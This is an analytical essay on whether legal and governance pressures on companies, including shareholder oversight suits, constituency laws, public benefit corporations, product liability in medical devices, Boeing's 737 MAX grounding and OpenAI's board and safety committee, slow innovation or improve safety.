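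That is a very large change in a court. On an evenly divided court of 12 judges, replacing one Republican appointee with a Democratic one raises the chance of a Democratic majority on a random panel from 50% to about 64%. By the same estimate, that increase would lower patents by about 6%. The test also cannot separate weak suits from sound ones, as Kempf and Spalt acknowledge. Less business-friendly judges may rule differently on employment or regulation too. Still, *Courting Innovation* (Hassan, Houston and Karim, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from a different event, finding that companies innovated more after a court decision reduced the threat of class actions, especially in high technology and competitive industries.

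### The duty to watch for critical safety risks

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who breach their duty of oversight to the company. This is often called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to the board's attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the warnings they receive through it. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

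These cases are hard to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Bad faith means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. But a company's charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for bad faith, though it can for carelessness.

For years, courts dismissed almost all claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could survive when the risk was central to the business. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed, and a lower court later did the same for a suit against Boeing's directors.

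Another 2019 case, about the drug developer Clovis Oncology, is closer to research. The company depended heavily on one experimental lung cancer drug, and its managers reported trial results in a way the trial's rules did not allow. Shareholders alleged that the board saw the warning signs and did nothing. The court allowed the claim, which was about the board's inaction rather than the drug's failure. By contrast, in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the court dismissed most of the claims and refused to make directors liable for business risks that had turned out badly.

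### Whether safety suits would deter research

In principle, Delaware law holds directors liable for failing to monitor the company, but not for taking business risks. This distinction matters for research. In a hypothetical example, a manager expects a payoff of 3.0 from an exploratory project and 2.5 from a routine one. The exploratory project has a 10% chance of causing a safety incident, and a lawsuit would reduce the manager's payoff by 6.

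If every incident leads to a suit, exploration is worth 3.0 − 0.6, or 2.4, and the manager chooses routine work. If the manager can avoid suits by running a proper safety process that lowers the payoff by 0.2, exploration is worth 2.8, so the manager runs the process and explores. The threat of a suit then improves safety without stopping the project.

This works only if courts can recognize a proper process. Suppose a manager who ran one still gets sued after a share *e* of incidents. Exploration is then worth 2.8 − 0.6*e*, and the manager prefers it only if *e* is below 0.5. Judges see these cases after a disaster, when earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The share price losses that Kempf and Spalt measured also show that a suit can be costly even when the court dismisses it.

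The two kinds of claim can be hard to tell apart. After several Model S cars caught fire in 2013 and Tesla's share price fell, a shareholder brought a derivative suit accusing the company's leaders of breaching their duties. Lin and colleagues use this as an example of investors punishing innovation because they do not understand it, but someone worried about battery fires might see it as an attempt to enforce safety. If courts can't tell which description is right, managers will treat safety suits as another penalty for trying something new.

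Safety suits could also have little effect of either kind. According to Ahn and colleagues, suits for breach of duty rarely, if ever, make directors liable, and insurance often covers much of a settlement. Toynbee notes that most stand-alone derivative suits concern matters such as executive pay, acquisitions and deals with insiders. The universal demand studies therefore measure a general threat of lawsuits, of which safety claims are a small part.

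The most relevant evidence on safety comes from product recalls. *Sue me if you can*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who examined more than 30 years of data, reports that companies under universal demand laws were about 30% less likely than other companies to announce a recall. *The Boeing Lesson* (American Marketing Association, 2024) attributes this to managers having less fear of a later suit, which would otherwise counter the temptation to avoid a recall's immediate costs. Fewer recalls could also mean fewer dangerous products, but it is hard to see why making managers harder to sue would make products safer.

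This result and the finding on exploration depend on the same laws, so neither is reliable unless those laws really did reduce the risk of suits. If they did, they seem to have both encouraged exploration and weakened safety. But the two effects may have come from a lower risk of different kinds of suits. A state could then protect directors from claims over failed projects while keeping claims over ignored dangers, and lose less exploration or safety.

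This problem would be hardest for an AI developer's directors when tests show that a new model is both highly capable and possibly dangerous. The warnings would be on record, so releasing the model could look like ignoring them. Delay would be the easiest defense, but directors could also protect themselves by examining the warnings, requiring changes and recording why they considered the remaining risk acceptable. This would slow capability progress less than delay. A poorly designed duty might encourage directors not to ask for tests at all, although Delaware's requirement to set up a reporting system limits that temptation.

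The Caremark duty is still a duty to the company. Shareholders bring the suit, and any damages repay the company's losses, such as fines and lost sales. Shareholders have much weaker grounds to sue when a danger falls mainly on outsiders and the company has broken no law.

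## Laws that let directors weigh interests other than shareholders'

Most US states have passed constituency laws, which let directors consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. One study found that companies obtained at least 6.4% more patents after these laws were passed. If companies whose boards look beyond shareholders also invent more, wider duties might do little to slow an AI developer's capability progress. But these laws also protect managers from takeovers, and an analysis that accounted for other takeover laws found almost no effect on patents.

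### What the laws allow

Under Pennsylvania's law, directors may consider how a decision affects employees, suppliers, customers and the communities where the company operates, and they do not have to treat any group's interests as dominant. Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe (2018), in *Directors' Duties Laws and Long-Term Firm Value*, counted 35 states that passed such laws between 1984 and 2006. All the laws now permit directors to weigh these interests without requiring it. Connecticut's law did require it until 2010, when the state changed "shall" to "may".

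In 26 of the 35 states with these laws, the law covers every decision a board makes. In the other nine, it applies only to takeovers and other changes of control. The laws give directors a defense against shareholders' lawsuits, but none of them gives employees, towns or anyone else who loses out a right to sue the directors.

Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, so a constituency law is most useful as a defense when a company is for sale. A 1986 Delaware decision, *Revlon*, requires a board that is selling the company to get the best price it can for shareholders. Delaware has no constituency law, but courts in other states often follow Delaware, and a constituency law in those states can free a board from the *Revlon* rule.

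It is uncertain how far directors used their new freedom. *Not All Technologies Are Created Equal for Stakeholders* (Conti and Novelli, 2022) cites two studies in which companies took between 9% and 20% more actions that favored employees, customers and similar groups after the laws passed. However, *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy*, a Cato Institute brief on research by Benjamin Bennett and colleagues, reports that weakening directors' duties to shareholders does not necessarily lead them to give more weight to other groups or to the long term.

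### More patents after constituency laws

*The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) used difference-in-differences to compare companies in the 34 states that passed constituency laws with companies in the 16 that did not. The data contained about 160,000 company observations, according to MIT News' *A stake in innovation*. After a law passed, patents rose by at least 6.4% and citations per patent by at least 6.3%, which together mean roughly 13% more citations in total. A company with eight patents a year would gain about half a patent a year.

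Flammer and Kacperczyk argue that the laws encouraged experiments and made employees more inventive. Kacperczyk told MIT News that employees take more risks when the company protects them, because a breakthrough takes time and pursuing one can put their careers at risk. This is Manso's argument about tolerance for failure, applied to researchers instead of managers. The gains were larger in consumer industries and in less environmentally friendly ones, where customers and communities may have more reason to press a company for something new.

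A second version of the study by Cremers and colleagues (Sepe, Guernsey and Cremers, 2018) supports part of this explanation. It found that constituency laws improved both employees' job security and innovation, but that these benefits disappeared at companies where managers were more likely to serve themselves at shareholders' expense.

Changes in executives' pay may also have affected what companies invented. Romec found that chief executives' wealth became less sensitive to the share price after the laws, mostly at companies under the most short-term pressure to keep that price high. A chief executive who loses less from a temporary fall in the share price can more easily support a slow project. Some of the gain that Flammer and Kacperczyk attribute to secure employees could have come from more patient executives.

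### Less general technology

Conti and Novelli asked whether constituency laws also changed the kind of technology that companies developed. Employees learn skills that are useful mainly to one company, and suppliers adapt their factories to its orders. Both lose some of that investment if the company moves to another industry, which is easier when its technology is more general, meaning that many industries can use it. Companies that pay more attention to employees and suppliers might therefore avoid more general technologies.

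In Conti and Novelli's hypothetical example, a vaccine company can develop either a technology that works only against viruses or one that might also treat cancer. The broader technology may be worth more to shareholders. But if it leads the company to stop making vaccines, its vaccine specialists' experience loses much of its value, and hospitals may be left with equipment they bought for its products.

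To measure generality, Conti and Novelli looked at the technical fields of the later patents that cited each patent. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is the share of citations that come from field *j*, the score is

1 − Σ *s<sub>j</sub>*².

A patent whose citations all come from one field scores zero. If half the citations come from one field, 30% from another and 20% from a third, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. Conti and Novelli then multiplied each score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations, because patents with few citations otherwise score too low.

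They scored 466,058 patents from applications filed between 1976 and 2000. After a constituency law, the average score fell by 0.014, or about 2.6% of its mean of 0.548. This is a small change, equivalent in the three-field example to moving about 2% of the citations from the least common field to the most common one.

The fall was about 50% larger in industries whose profits were one standard deviation harder to predict, where employees and suppliers have more reason to fear that a company will leave. It was slightly smaller in more competitive industries, where employees and suppliers can more easily take their skills and equipment to another firm. Both results fit the theory. The effect remained when Conti and Novelli excluded companies from Delaware and California.

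The timing is less convincing, because generality fell one year after a law passed, which is fast for a change in the direction of research. Companies may instead have changed which existing inventions they tried to patent.

Flammer and Kacperczyk found no change in patent generality. Conti and Novelli found the same when they weighted every company equally, and found a decline only when they gave more weight to companies with more patents. The decline was therefore concentrated among companies with many patents, and a few large companies could account for much of it.

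Conti and Novelli give machine learning algorithms as an example of a highly general technology, but their reasoning applies poorly to a company that already specializes in general AI models. Its employees have built their skills around those models and its customers have built products on them, so both groups would have more to lose if the company gave up general models for a narrow product.

### Wider duties or protection from takeovers

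According to MIT News, states often passed constituency laws to protect local companies from hostile takeovers. This makes it less likely that inventive companies got the laws passed for their own benefit, and Conti and Novelli report that only eight companies, in five states, may have lobbied for them. But the laws' purpose also means they may have affected research by protecting managers from takeovers.

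Some evidence suggests that these laws did provide protection. Karpoff and Wittry list a 2011 study by Afonso, which found that companies covered by constituency or poison pill laws were 5% less likely to receive a takeover bid. The size of the gain in patents would also fit this explanation, since it is smaller than the gain Chemmanur and Tian associated with one extra takeover defense.

The effects of constituency laws are hard to separate from those of other takeover laws, because most constituency laws date from 1985 to 1990, when states were adopting several kinds of takeover law. Cremers and colleagues found that states with a fair price law were more likely to pass a constituency law later. The doubts about using state takeover laws as experiments therefore apply to constituency laws too.

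Karpoff and Wittry's 2015 draft included constituency laws among the controls in its replication of Atanassov's study. The estimates for constituency laws were close to zero in this analysis, which also included the other takeover laws.

| Outcome, three years ahead | Estimate for constituency laws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| Citations per patent | 0.001 | 0.006 |

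For a company with an average number of patents, the 95% range runs from about 3% fewer patents to 2% more, which excludes a gain of 6.4%. For a company with a tenth as many patents, the range is wider, from about 15% fewer to 11% more, and does not exclude that gain. Both studies could be right if the gains went mainly to companies with few patents. Otherwise, at least part of the gain that Flammer and Kacperczyk found probably came from something other than constituency laws.

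A separate 2013 working paper by Atanassov found that constituency laws reduced innovation. Cremers and colleagues point out that the paper treated Maryland as a state without such a law and did not control for other takeover laws, so it is weak evidence of harm.

Conti and Novelli controlled for other takeover laws, and their result for generality largely held. This makes it less likely that those laws caused the change. But a constituency law is itself a takeover defense, so controlling for the other laws cannot separate the effect of directors' wider duties from the effect of the takeover protection that comes with them.

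Evidence on company value has the same limitation. Cremers and colleagues found that companies' market value rose by 3.3% relative to their assets after states passed constituency laws. The gain was larger at companies that depended more on employees, lenders or a major customer. The researchers suggest these groups commit more to a company when a new owner is less likely to break the company's promises to them. If so, these groups benefit because the board can refuse a takeover.

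If wider duties increase innovation, the gain should be larger in the 26 states whose constituency laws cover all decisions than in the nine whose laws cover only changes of control. A similar gain in both groups would suggest that protection from takeovers was the main cause.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. This requirement goes further than constituency laws, which only allow directors to consider interests other than shareholders'. Delaware has offered public benefit corporations since 2013. Its statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter.

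Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since 2021 and OpenAI since October 2025, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). Because Delaware has no constituency law, this form gives their boards a freedom that directors of ordinary Delaware companies lack, especially in a sale. Their duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others also applies in takeovers, so a board could cite public safety to refuse a high bid. That also gives managers some protection from a hostile buyer.

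The duty is still loose, because the statute does not say how much weight safety should get against profit, and courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum stake, normally 2% of the shares. A board could delay a risky model or release it and defend either choice as a reasonable balance. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* concludes that the form gives directors discretion without directing how they use it.

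A public benefit corporation can also become an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's AI company xAI did so in 2024, after about a year as a Nevada public benefit corporation.

The patent studies of constituency laws cannot show how public benefit corporations invest or innovate, because their data end in 2006, seven years before Delaware introduced the form. A simple comparison with ordinary companies would not isolate the form's effect either, since founders who choose it may already differ in how patient or cautious they are. A company can adopt the form and still build some of the most capable models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But OpenAI was already a leading developer when it converted, so its earlier progress is not evidence of the form's effect.

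### Permission to consider safety and power to stop a project

Apart from Atanassov's working paper, estimates of how constituency laws affect patents range from almost no effect to a gain of about 6%. These estimates give little reason to expect a company to invent less just because its directors may consider people other than shareholders, but they are not strong enough to show that it will invent more.

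Even the larger estimate would not show how much a safety veto slows progress, because a constituency law does not by itself block any project. It gives directors an additional lawful reason for a decision, which they can ignore whenever they want to go ahead with a project. A safety committee with a veto can stop a project even if managers and shareholders want it, and the prospect of a veto can push managers toward routine work.

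The laws also protect different people than safety oversight does. Employees, suppliers and customers usually gain when a company grows, so directors can often help them by investing in more research. A dangerous AI model could harm people who have no dealings with its developer and gain nothing from its success. To protect those people, directors might have to stop profitable research that employees and customers want to continue.

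A public benefit corporation's board could stop or delay a project, but its duty to balance shareholders' interests with others does not guarantee that it will. The effect on AI capability progress would depend on how often the board did so and whether researchers could change the project and continue. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft can refuse to approve a product whatever its maker's board prefers, so those industries offer more direct evidence about the effect of a veto.

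## Product safety in medical devices and aircraft

Makers of medical devices and aircraft face pressure over safety itself, which the shareholder studies do not measure. Regulators must approve their products, injured customers sue them, and the press reports their accidents. The research on devices deals mostly with lawsuits and publicity, and its results are mixed. Patents for reducing radiation roughly doubled after a scandal over overdoses, but patents for implants fell by about a third after patients sued a supplier of raw materials. In aviation, a regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which was dangerous, and then had to ground it.

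### Liability costs and research spending

Under product liability law, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. A company that expects such suits can do more research to find a safer design, or drop the product and do less.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that among large US manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs, those with higher costs did more research and launched more products. At very high costs, the relation reversed. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a company that would otherwise spend 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%.

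The direction of cause is uncertain. Looking back on this work in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) notes that industries with rapid technological change also had high liability costs relative to sales. If inventive companies attract lawsuits, as Kempf and Spalt found for class actions, research and liability costs would rise together even if neither affected the other. Liability may also not be why research is lower where liability costs are highest, since the industries with those costs may be older ones with well-known hazards and little research. Viscusi thinks companies facing the highest costs withdraw products or never launch them.

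Lawsuit costs have led some companies to withdraw products. An Econlib article describes how the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending its Copper-7 contraceptive device against four lawsuits. Searle won, but the device brought in only $11 million a year, and the company stopped selling it.

### Pressure that led to safer devices

Doctors who fear malpractice suits want devices that make a bad outcome less likely. Twenty-five US states introduced or removed caps on damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial harm between 1985 and 2005. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared medical device patents across states and years. Inventors applied for about 14% fewer of these patents when their state had a cap, or about four fewer a year in a state with the median of 28.

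In theory, a cap could have raised or lowered the number. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor values a device by its benefit to the patient minus the probability of a lawsuit times its cost. The table applies this to three hypothetical devices.

| Device | Benefit to patient | Risk of a suit | Value if a suit costs 8 | Value if a suit costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10 | 30% | 7.6 | 8.8 |
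| New and safer | 9 | 10% | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| New, more effective and riskier | 11.5 | 60% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

The doctor buys the safer device when suits are expensive, even though it helps patients slightly less, but switches to the riskier one when a cap halves the cost of suits. Liability therefore encourages the invention of safer devices and discourages riskier ones, and the 14% fall in patents suggests that the encouragement was stronger on average. The fall was large in surgery and orthopedics, where about one doctor in five faces a claim each year, but small and not significant in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% do. Neither the most-cited fifth of patents nor the least-cited fifth changed significantly.

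Caps affected inventors only in the state that passed them, which is odd because device makers sell across the country. Galasso and Luo point out that many inventors are practicing doctors, who respond to the law they work under. Doctors contributed to about 19% of the device patents from 1990 to 1996, and the estimated fall for those patents was twice as large as for the rest. Because states changed their laws at different times, the main estimate could also have the problem that Baker examined in the takeover studies. A separate test avoided this by comparing the states that adopted caps with only those that never had one. Patents fell in the six most inventive adopting states, mostly after five or six years, but barely changed in the ten smaller ones.

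Publicity can have a similar effect without any change in the law. In October 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical center had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set up its computed tomography (CT) scanner incorrectly. *The New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on the risks of medical radiation.

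In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for controlling or shielding radiation with other patents for the same kinds of machine. From 2010, the average category of radiation-control patents had 1.78 more patents a year than the expected 1.63, a rise of about 110%. The other patents held steady, so companies do not seem to have cut other work to develop radiation controls. FDA filings for new radiation-based diagnostic products also rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and the increase came from products whose descriptions mentioned radiation dose.

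The size of the patent increase is less certain than its direction. The main comparison includes only eight categories of radiation-control patents, with a total of 234 patents. When other kinds of device were the comparison group, the estimated increase was 56% to 87%. The strictest version, which left out companies active in both groups, gave 36%.

Some of the new features were simple, such as an alarm that sounded when a dose passed a preset limit. A more ambitious one was iterative reconstruction, a method from the 1970s that builds an image by repeatedly improving a first guess. It can cut the dose by up to 90%, but manufacturers had shelved it because early computers needed about 45 minutes for each image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even after 2010, it was slower than the usual method, and radiologists had to learn to read the images it produced.

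Demand for safety helps explain why manufacturers worked on radiation control. High-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to comparable ones, but hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Hospitals were using the technology less while spending more on safer versions of it. The five largest manufacturers increased their radiation-control patents most.

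### Pressure that drove companies away

Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants until its products began to break apart inside patients. It went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

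DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on implants such as heart valves and artificial joints, which were not at the center of the lawsuits. From 1990 to 1995, patents in implant technologies were 36% lower than the trend in other medical devices would have predicted. Patents fell for small and large companies and for inventions of every quality. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk devices, an alternative measure of innovation, fell by about half.

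The harm fell on companies that had not been accused of anything, while suppliers' own research did not suffer. Patenting of the affected polymers did not decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for them.

The fall in patents might also have come from patients' fear of implants, or from implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo tested this by comparing US companies with foreign ones, which faced the same patients and liability law when they sold in the United States but could buy from foreign suppliers. Patents fell more at US companies, and the number of implant operations did not drop significantly. But the fall in patents began in 1990, before some large suppliers had left, so their withdrawal probably doesn't explain all of it.

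In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as their materials were sound and they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered over the next four to five years but never rose above their earlier path to make up for the gap, so the missing inventions look permanently lost rather than delayed.

Refusing to sell to implant makers was easier for DuPont than charging more to cover its legal costs. DuPont could not predict the suits, knew little about how its customers used the material, and sold it through wholesalers, who might have resold cheaper supplies to implant makers. If Vitek had sold 50,000 implants, a figure chosen only for illustration, DuPont would have needed another $800 for each one to cover those costs. Patients might have paid that for a working jaw.

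Lawsuits against device makers have a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a large group of suits was in progress, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the same type. These cases lasted about seven years on average, so the loss is equivalent to nearly three years of new products. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed, but by less.

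Product launches recovered soon after the cases ended, and the companies' other product lines were unaffected. Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patents. The companies seem to have kept inventing while they held back products. They may have held them back partly because a redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective. A similar response by an AI developer would delay releases without slowing capability progress.

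Devices that companies introduced during and after the suits were also safer. This conflicts with a study Viscusi cites, in which states that limited damages and liability had fewer accidental deaths. That study covered all accidents except those involving motor vehicles, so suits over medical devices could make the devices safer and still have little effect on total deaths.

### Who can make the product safer

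Scanner makers and polymer suppliers both faced public alarm over injured patients. The scanner makers could lower the radiation dose themselves, and hospitals would pay them to do so. DuPont, a polymer supplier, could not redesign a jaw implant and would lose almost no sales by leaving the implant market. Pressure led to safety research when it fell on a company that could fix the problem and earned enough from the product to make the work worthwhile.

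In Galasso and Luo's model, alarm about safety increases total invention if products are much less safe than science allows, because researchers have plenty to improve. If products are already close to that limit, alarm mainly discourages risky projects. CT scanners were far from the limit, since a way to cut the radiation dose had been available for decades.

Unpredictable penalties encourage companies to withdraw. In an experiment that Galasso and Luo cite, judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new products were safer on average. A company that expects judges to favor older products has less reason to develop a safer replacement.

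A leading AI developer is more like a scanner maker than like DuPont, because it controls how its models work and depends on them for its income. Its suppliers may be in DuPont's position. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw, because many AI companies are small enough to go bankrupt after an accident and leave their suppliers to face the claims.

### How Boeing's board oversaw safety

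An aircraft maker cannot sell a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. In 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

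The FAA's veto failed partly because the agency lacked information. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the change. According to a 2020 House transportation committee report, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

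Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breach of the Caremark duty. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim against them to go ahead, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. There had been no trial, and the court had to accept the shareholders' account if it was plausible, but that account drew on the board's own records. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly, no rule required managers to report on it, and warnings that reached managers did not reach directors.

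Boeing's directors argued that the company had followed FAA rules. The court replied that meeting a regulator's requirements did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation or product safety.

Boeing's board had already created a permanent safety committee in 2019. There is little direct evidence on how such committees affect research, and Boeing's accounts don't provide any. Its research spending fell from $3.3 billion in 2018 to $2.2 billion in 2021, then rose to $3.8 billion in 2024. The fall is much more likely to have come from the shortage of money caused by the grounding and the pandemic than from the committee.

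### What the grounding cost

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order just over 20 months later, on November 18, 2020. Boeing delivered 580 aircraft of the 737 family in 2018, 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020. The drop of 453 in 2019 is a better measure of the grounding's effect than the drop in 2020, because the pandemic reduced demand from March 2020.

The grounding of Boeing's MAX delayed customers' use of the aircraft much longer than it stopped production. Boeing kept building the MAX at a reduced rate until the end of 2019, halted production in January 2020 and restarted it in May. About 450 finished aircraft were waiting to be delivered when the grounding order ended.

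In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to customers, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and about $4 billion that it expected to lose from halting production and restarting it slowly. Its $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021 added roughly $0.7 billion for a fine and a fund for victims' families. The rest was compensation to airlines, which Boeing had largely counted already. These figures leave out canceled orders and most payments in the families' own lawsuits.

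The accidents also delayed other products. In January 2020 Boeing's new chief executive restarted planning for a new midsize airliner. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, both years behind schedule, were still waiting for certification at the end of 2025.

### The production limit after 2024

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had failed to refit four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's board had created a safety committee more than four years before the accident, but that had not been enough to fix the problems in the factory.

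The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. For much of the next year and a half, the limit had little direct effect, because quality problems and a strike kept output below it. Boeing didn't reach 38 a month until around the middle of 2025, and the FAA raised the limit to 42 that October.

Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, the most since 2018, when it delivered 806. It entered 2026 planning to build 47 MAX aircraft a month. Seven years after the first grounding order, each increase in production still required the FAA's consent.

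### Comparing prevention with a stoppage

A company that skips a safety review to save time may end up slower, because an accident can stop work for longer than preventing it would have. Boeing's experience supports this argument for oversight, which doesn't depend on managers being lazy.

It is hard to say how long prevention would have taken. After the first crash, Boeing began changing the software, and in March 2019 the FAA expected to make the changes compulsory by April, about six months after that crash. The work took far longer because engineers and regulators found more problems. A thorough review before 2017 might therefore have taken more than six months, but much of it could have run alongside the rest of development. Once the aircraft was in service, Boeing also had to repair hundreds of finished planes and regain the trust of regulators around the world.

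The comparison also depends on how likely the accident was. If prevention adds *m* months to a project and lowers the chance of a 20-month stoppage by *p*, it saves time on average only when 20*p* is greater than *m*. A one-month review has to lower the chance by more than five percentage points, and a six-month review by more than 30. The test is easier to pass when measured in money. If prevention had cost Boeing $1 billion, it would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of an $18.6 billion loss by about 5.4 points. Both calculations leave out the value of the 346 lives lost.

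One company's history is not enough to estimate *p*. Boeing is a well-known case because its aircraft crashed. Companies that took similar risks without an accident attract little attention, as do companies that spent months preventing accidents that would never have happened. An estimate of the average effect would have to include all of these companies.

Accidents also differ in how much work they stop. After the CT overdoses, the FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, and they kept selling scanners. After Vitek's failure, companies that made entirely different implants lost their suppliers. The 20-month figure applies to an aircraft model that had a design fault in every plane and that regulators could ground worldwide.

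## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, imposed its 2026 safety stops on itself, unlike Boeing, whose aircraft a regulator grounded. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer, paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn, and canceled one model shortly before release. Customers received a newer model within two months of the canceled model's planned release date. The effect on capability progress is much harder to establish, because outsiders don't know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have moved.

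### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Investors could not elect or remove directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Four of the six directors supported the decision, and three of those four were independent. Few boards in the corporate finance studies had as much freedom, because OpenAI's directors could replace the chief executive without answering to any shareholder.

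Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had supported the dismissal left the board.

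The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not stop the researchers from leaving. Microsoft had the computers they needed and a license to much of OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued their research there, where the nonprofit had no authority. The threat of dismissal is therefore weaker at an AI developer than at a manufacturer, whose factories stay behind when the managers leave.

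The board's dispute with Altman was not clearly about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If her account is accurate, the board had the information problem that the theory of friendly boards describes.

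The crisis had little visible effect on OpenAI's work. The company delayed opening its store for customized chatbots from November 2023 to January 2024, but any effect of five days of turmoil on the progress of its models would be hard to detect.

By March 2024, every outside director except Adam D'Angelo had joined after Altman first became chief executive. By Nguyen, Vu and Yin's definition, most of the board was therefore co-opted. This label overstates Altman's influence, because two of the new directors were compromise choices made during the November 2023 crisis. Still, directors who remember that crisis have reason to doubt that they could dismiss Altman again.

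### The safety committee and the 2025 restructuring

In May 2024, the board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

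In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and replace all of the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, set conditions before allowing the change. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The safety committee remained part of the Foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.

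These terms give the committee more formal power than most board committees have, but it is not very separate from the company. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they oversaw a company they helped to run.

Managers make the day-to-day decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. The board's committee oversees those decisions.

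| Body | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's leadership | Pauses training, cancels releases | Answers to the board, and also wants the company to succeed |
| Safety and Security Committee | Requires safety measures, halts releases | Relies heavily on information from the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and replaces the company's directors | Shares most of its directors with the company |

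The committee's explicit power to halt a release would not necessarily stop capability progress, because OpenAI could continue training a model that it had to keep from customers, and its researchers could use that model in their own work. However, the framework also requires safeguards during development for a model at its "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards only before release.

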